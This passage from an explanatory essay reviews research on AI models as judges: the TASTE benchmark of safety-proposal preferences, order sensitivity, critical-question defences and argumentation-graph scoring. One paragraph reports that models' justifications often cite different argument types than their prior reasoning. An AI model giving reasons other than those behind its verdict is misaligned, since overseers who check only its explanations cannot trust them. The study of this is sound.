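*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can help people decide which AI risk problems deserve work. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best and was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5, which had the highest score on the conceptual reasoning index.

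To establish the human standard, Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers to rate 135 proposals. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgments they felt strongly confident about after discussing them with a partner. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement to 77 per cent.

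The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A reader of the forum post *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources "to give a considered opinion". If that reader is right, some of the preferences that models failed to predict may not have been very good. But the preferences weren't just noise, since researchers who had taken no part in the discussion agreed with most of them.

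This evidence shows that AI judges' ability to rate critiques may not extend to deciding what is important. A judge might see that Alexander's climate parallel refutes Acemoglu's argument as stated, and still judge poorly whether present harms from AI deserve more attention than future ones. The evidence doesn't show that AI judges misunderstand parallels, because the proposals weren't arguments by parallel.

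Some models changed their stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. Anyone who uses an AI to compare two arguments in a debate should therefore ask it twice, with the order reversed. Averaging the two answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models most sensitive to order also tended to do worse after averaging.

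Models also gave too much weight to the question that had inspired a proposal. They were instructed not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but for pairs with the same question, 42 per cent of their explanations seemed to rest on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. As with Bhatia and Oaksford's jurors, it may be safer to remove a distraction than to tell the judge to ignore it.

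Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed results. Some models inferred from the examples which techniques particular researchers liked, then looked for those techniques in new proposals. A judge trained on examples of good parallels could similarly learn to look for phrases like "by the same reasoning".

### Would critical questions help?

A judge might do better if it had to answer Walton's critical questions before giving a score. To assess a parallel, it could write out both arguments line by line, explain why the parallel argument fails and test whether that explanation also applies to the target. In the Aunt Dahlia example, it could check whether the first premise could be true even if nobody had any moral duties. It could be, because she could still believe that Bertie had one.

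Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested something related. They used 200 moral dilemmas without a clearly right answer and nine leading models:

1. A model gives its verdict on a dilemma, with reasons.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main type of argument in those reasons, such as an analogy or an appeal to consequences, and adapts Walton's questions for that type to the dilemma.
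3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two AI judges score whether the answers are reasonable to believe, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

The models mostly defended themselves well. When they failed, it was usually because their answers gave too little support, and less often because the answers were irrelevant or implausible. The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time about whether a defence had failed, so AI judges can apply the method consistently, though judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. Since the dilemmas had no right answers, the experiment couldn't show whether the questions make a judge's verdicts more accurate.

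Answers with a lot of hedging were more likely to fail, while answer length made little difference. The hedged answers may have been weaker. But if the judges were marking down expressions of doubt, they would be unfair to anyone who weighs a parallel correctly, because the right conclusion is often that the comparison "somewhat weakens the argument".

Henselmans and colleagues also compared each model's reasoning before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. An AI judge may therefore reject a parallel for reasons other than those it gives, and checking only its explanation could miss a fault in the verdict.

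Another approach uses a formula for part of the judging. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) treats a debate as a graph in which each argument attacks or supports others, and a fixed rule calculates how acceptable each argument is. In such a graph, a parallel attacks the target argument, and a relevant difference between the two cases attacks the parallel.

For example, a simple rule might multiply each argument's starting score by one minus the score of its attacker. Suppose the target starts at 0.7 and the parallel at 0.6. If the defender doesn't reply, the target falls to 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. Suppose instead that the defender names a relevant difference with a score of 0.5. This lowers the parallel to 0.3, and the target ends at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. These scores measure how well the arguments withstand objections, not how likely their conclusions are to be true.

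*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) used a method of this kind on six sets of decisions. A language model assessed the individual arguments, a separate decision model supplied a starting estimate for each possible answer, and a formula combined the assessments with the estimates. The method was right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.0 per cent for the decision model alone. It helped most when the decision model's estimates were uncertain.

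The improvement was small and depended on the starting estimates. When the language model supplied those too, accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent. Using a formula can ensure that a judge takes the defender's reply into account, but it doesn't show whether 0.6 was the right starting estimate for the parallel.
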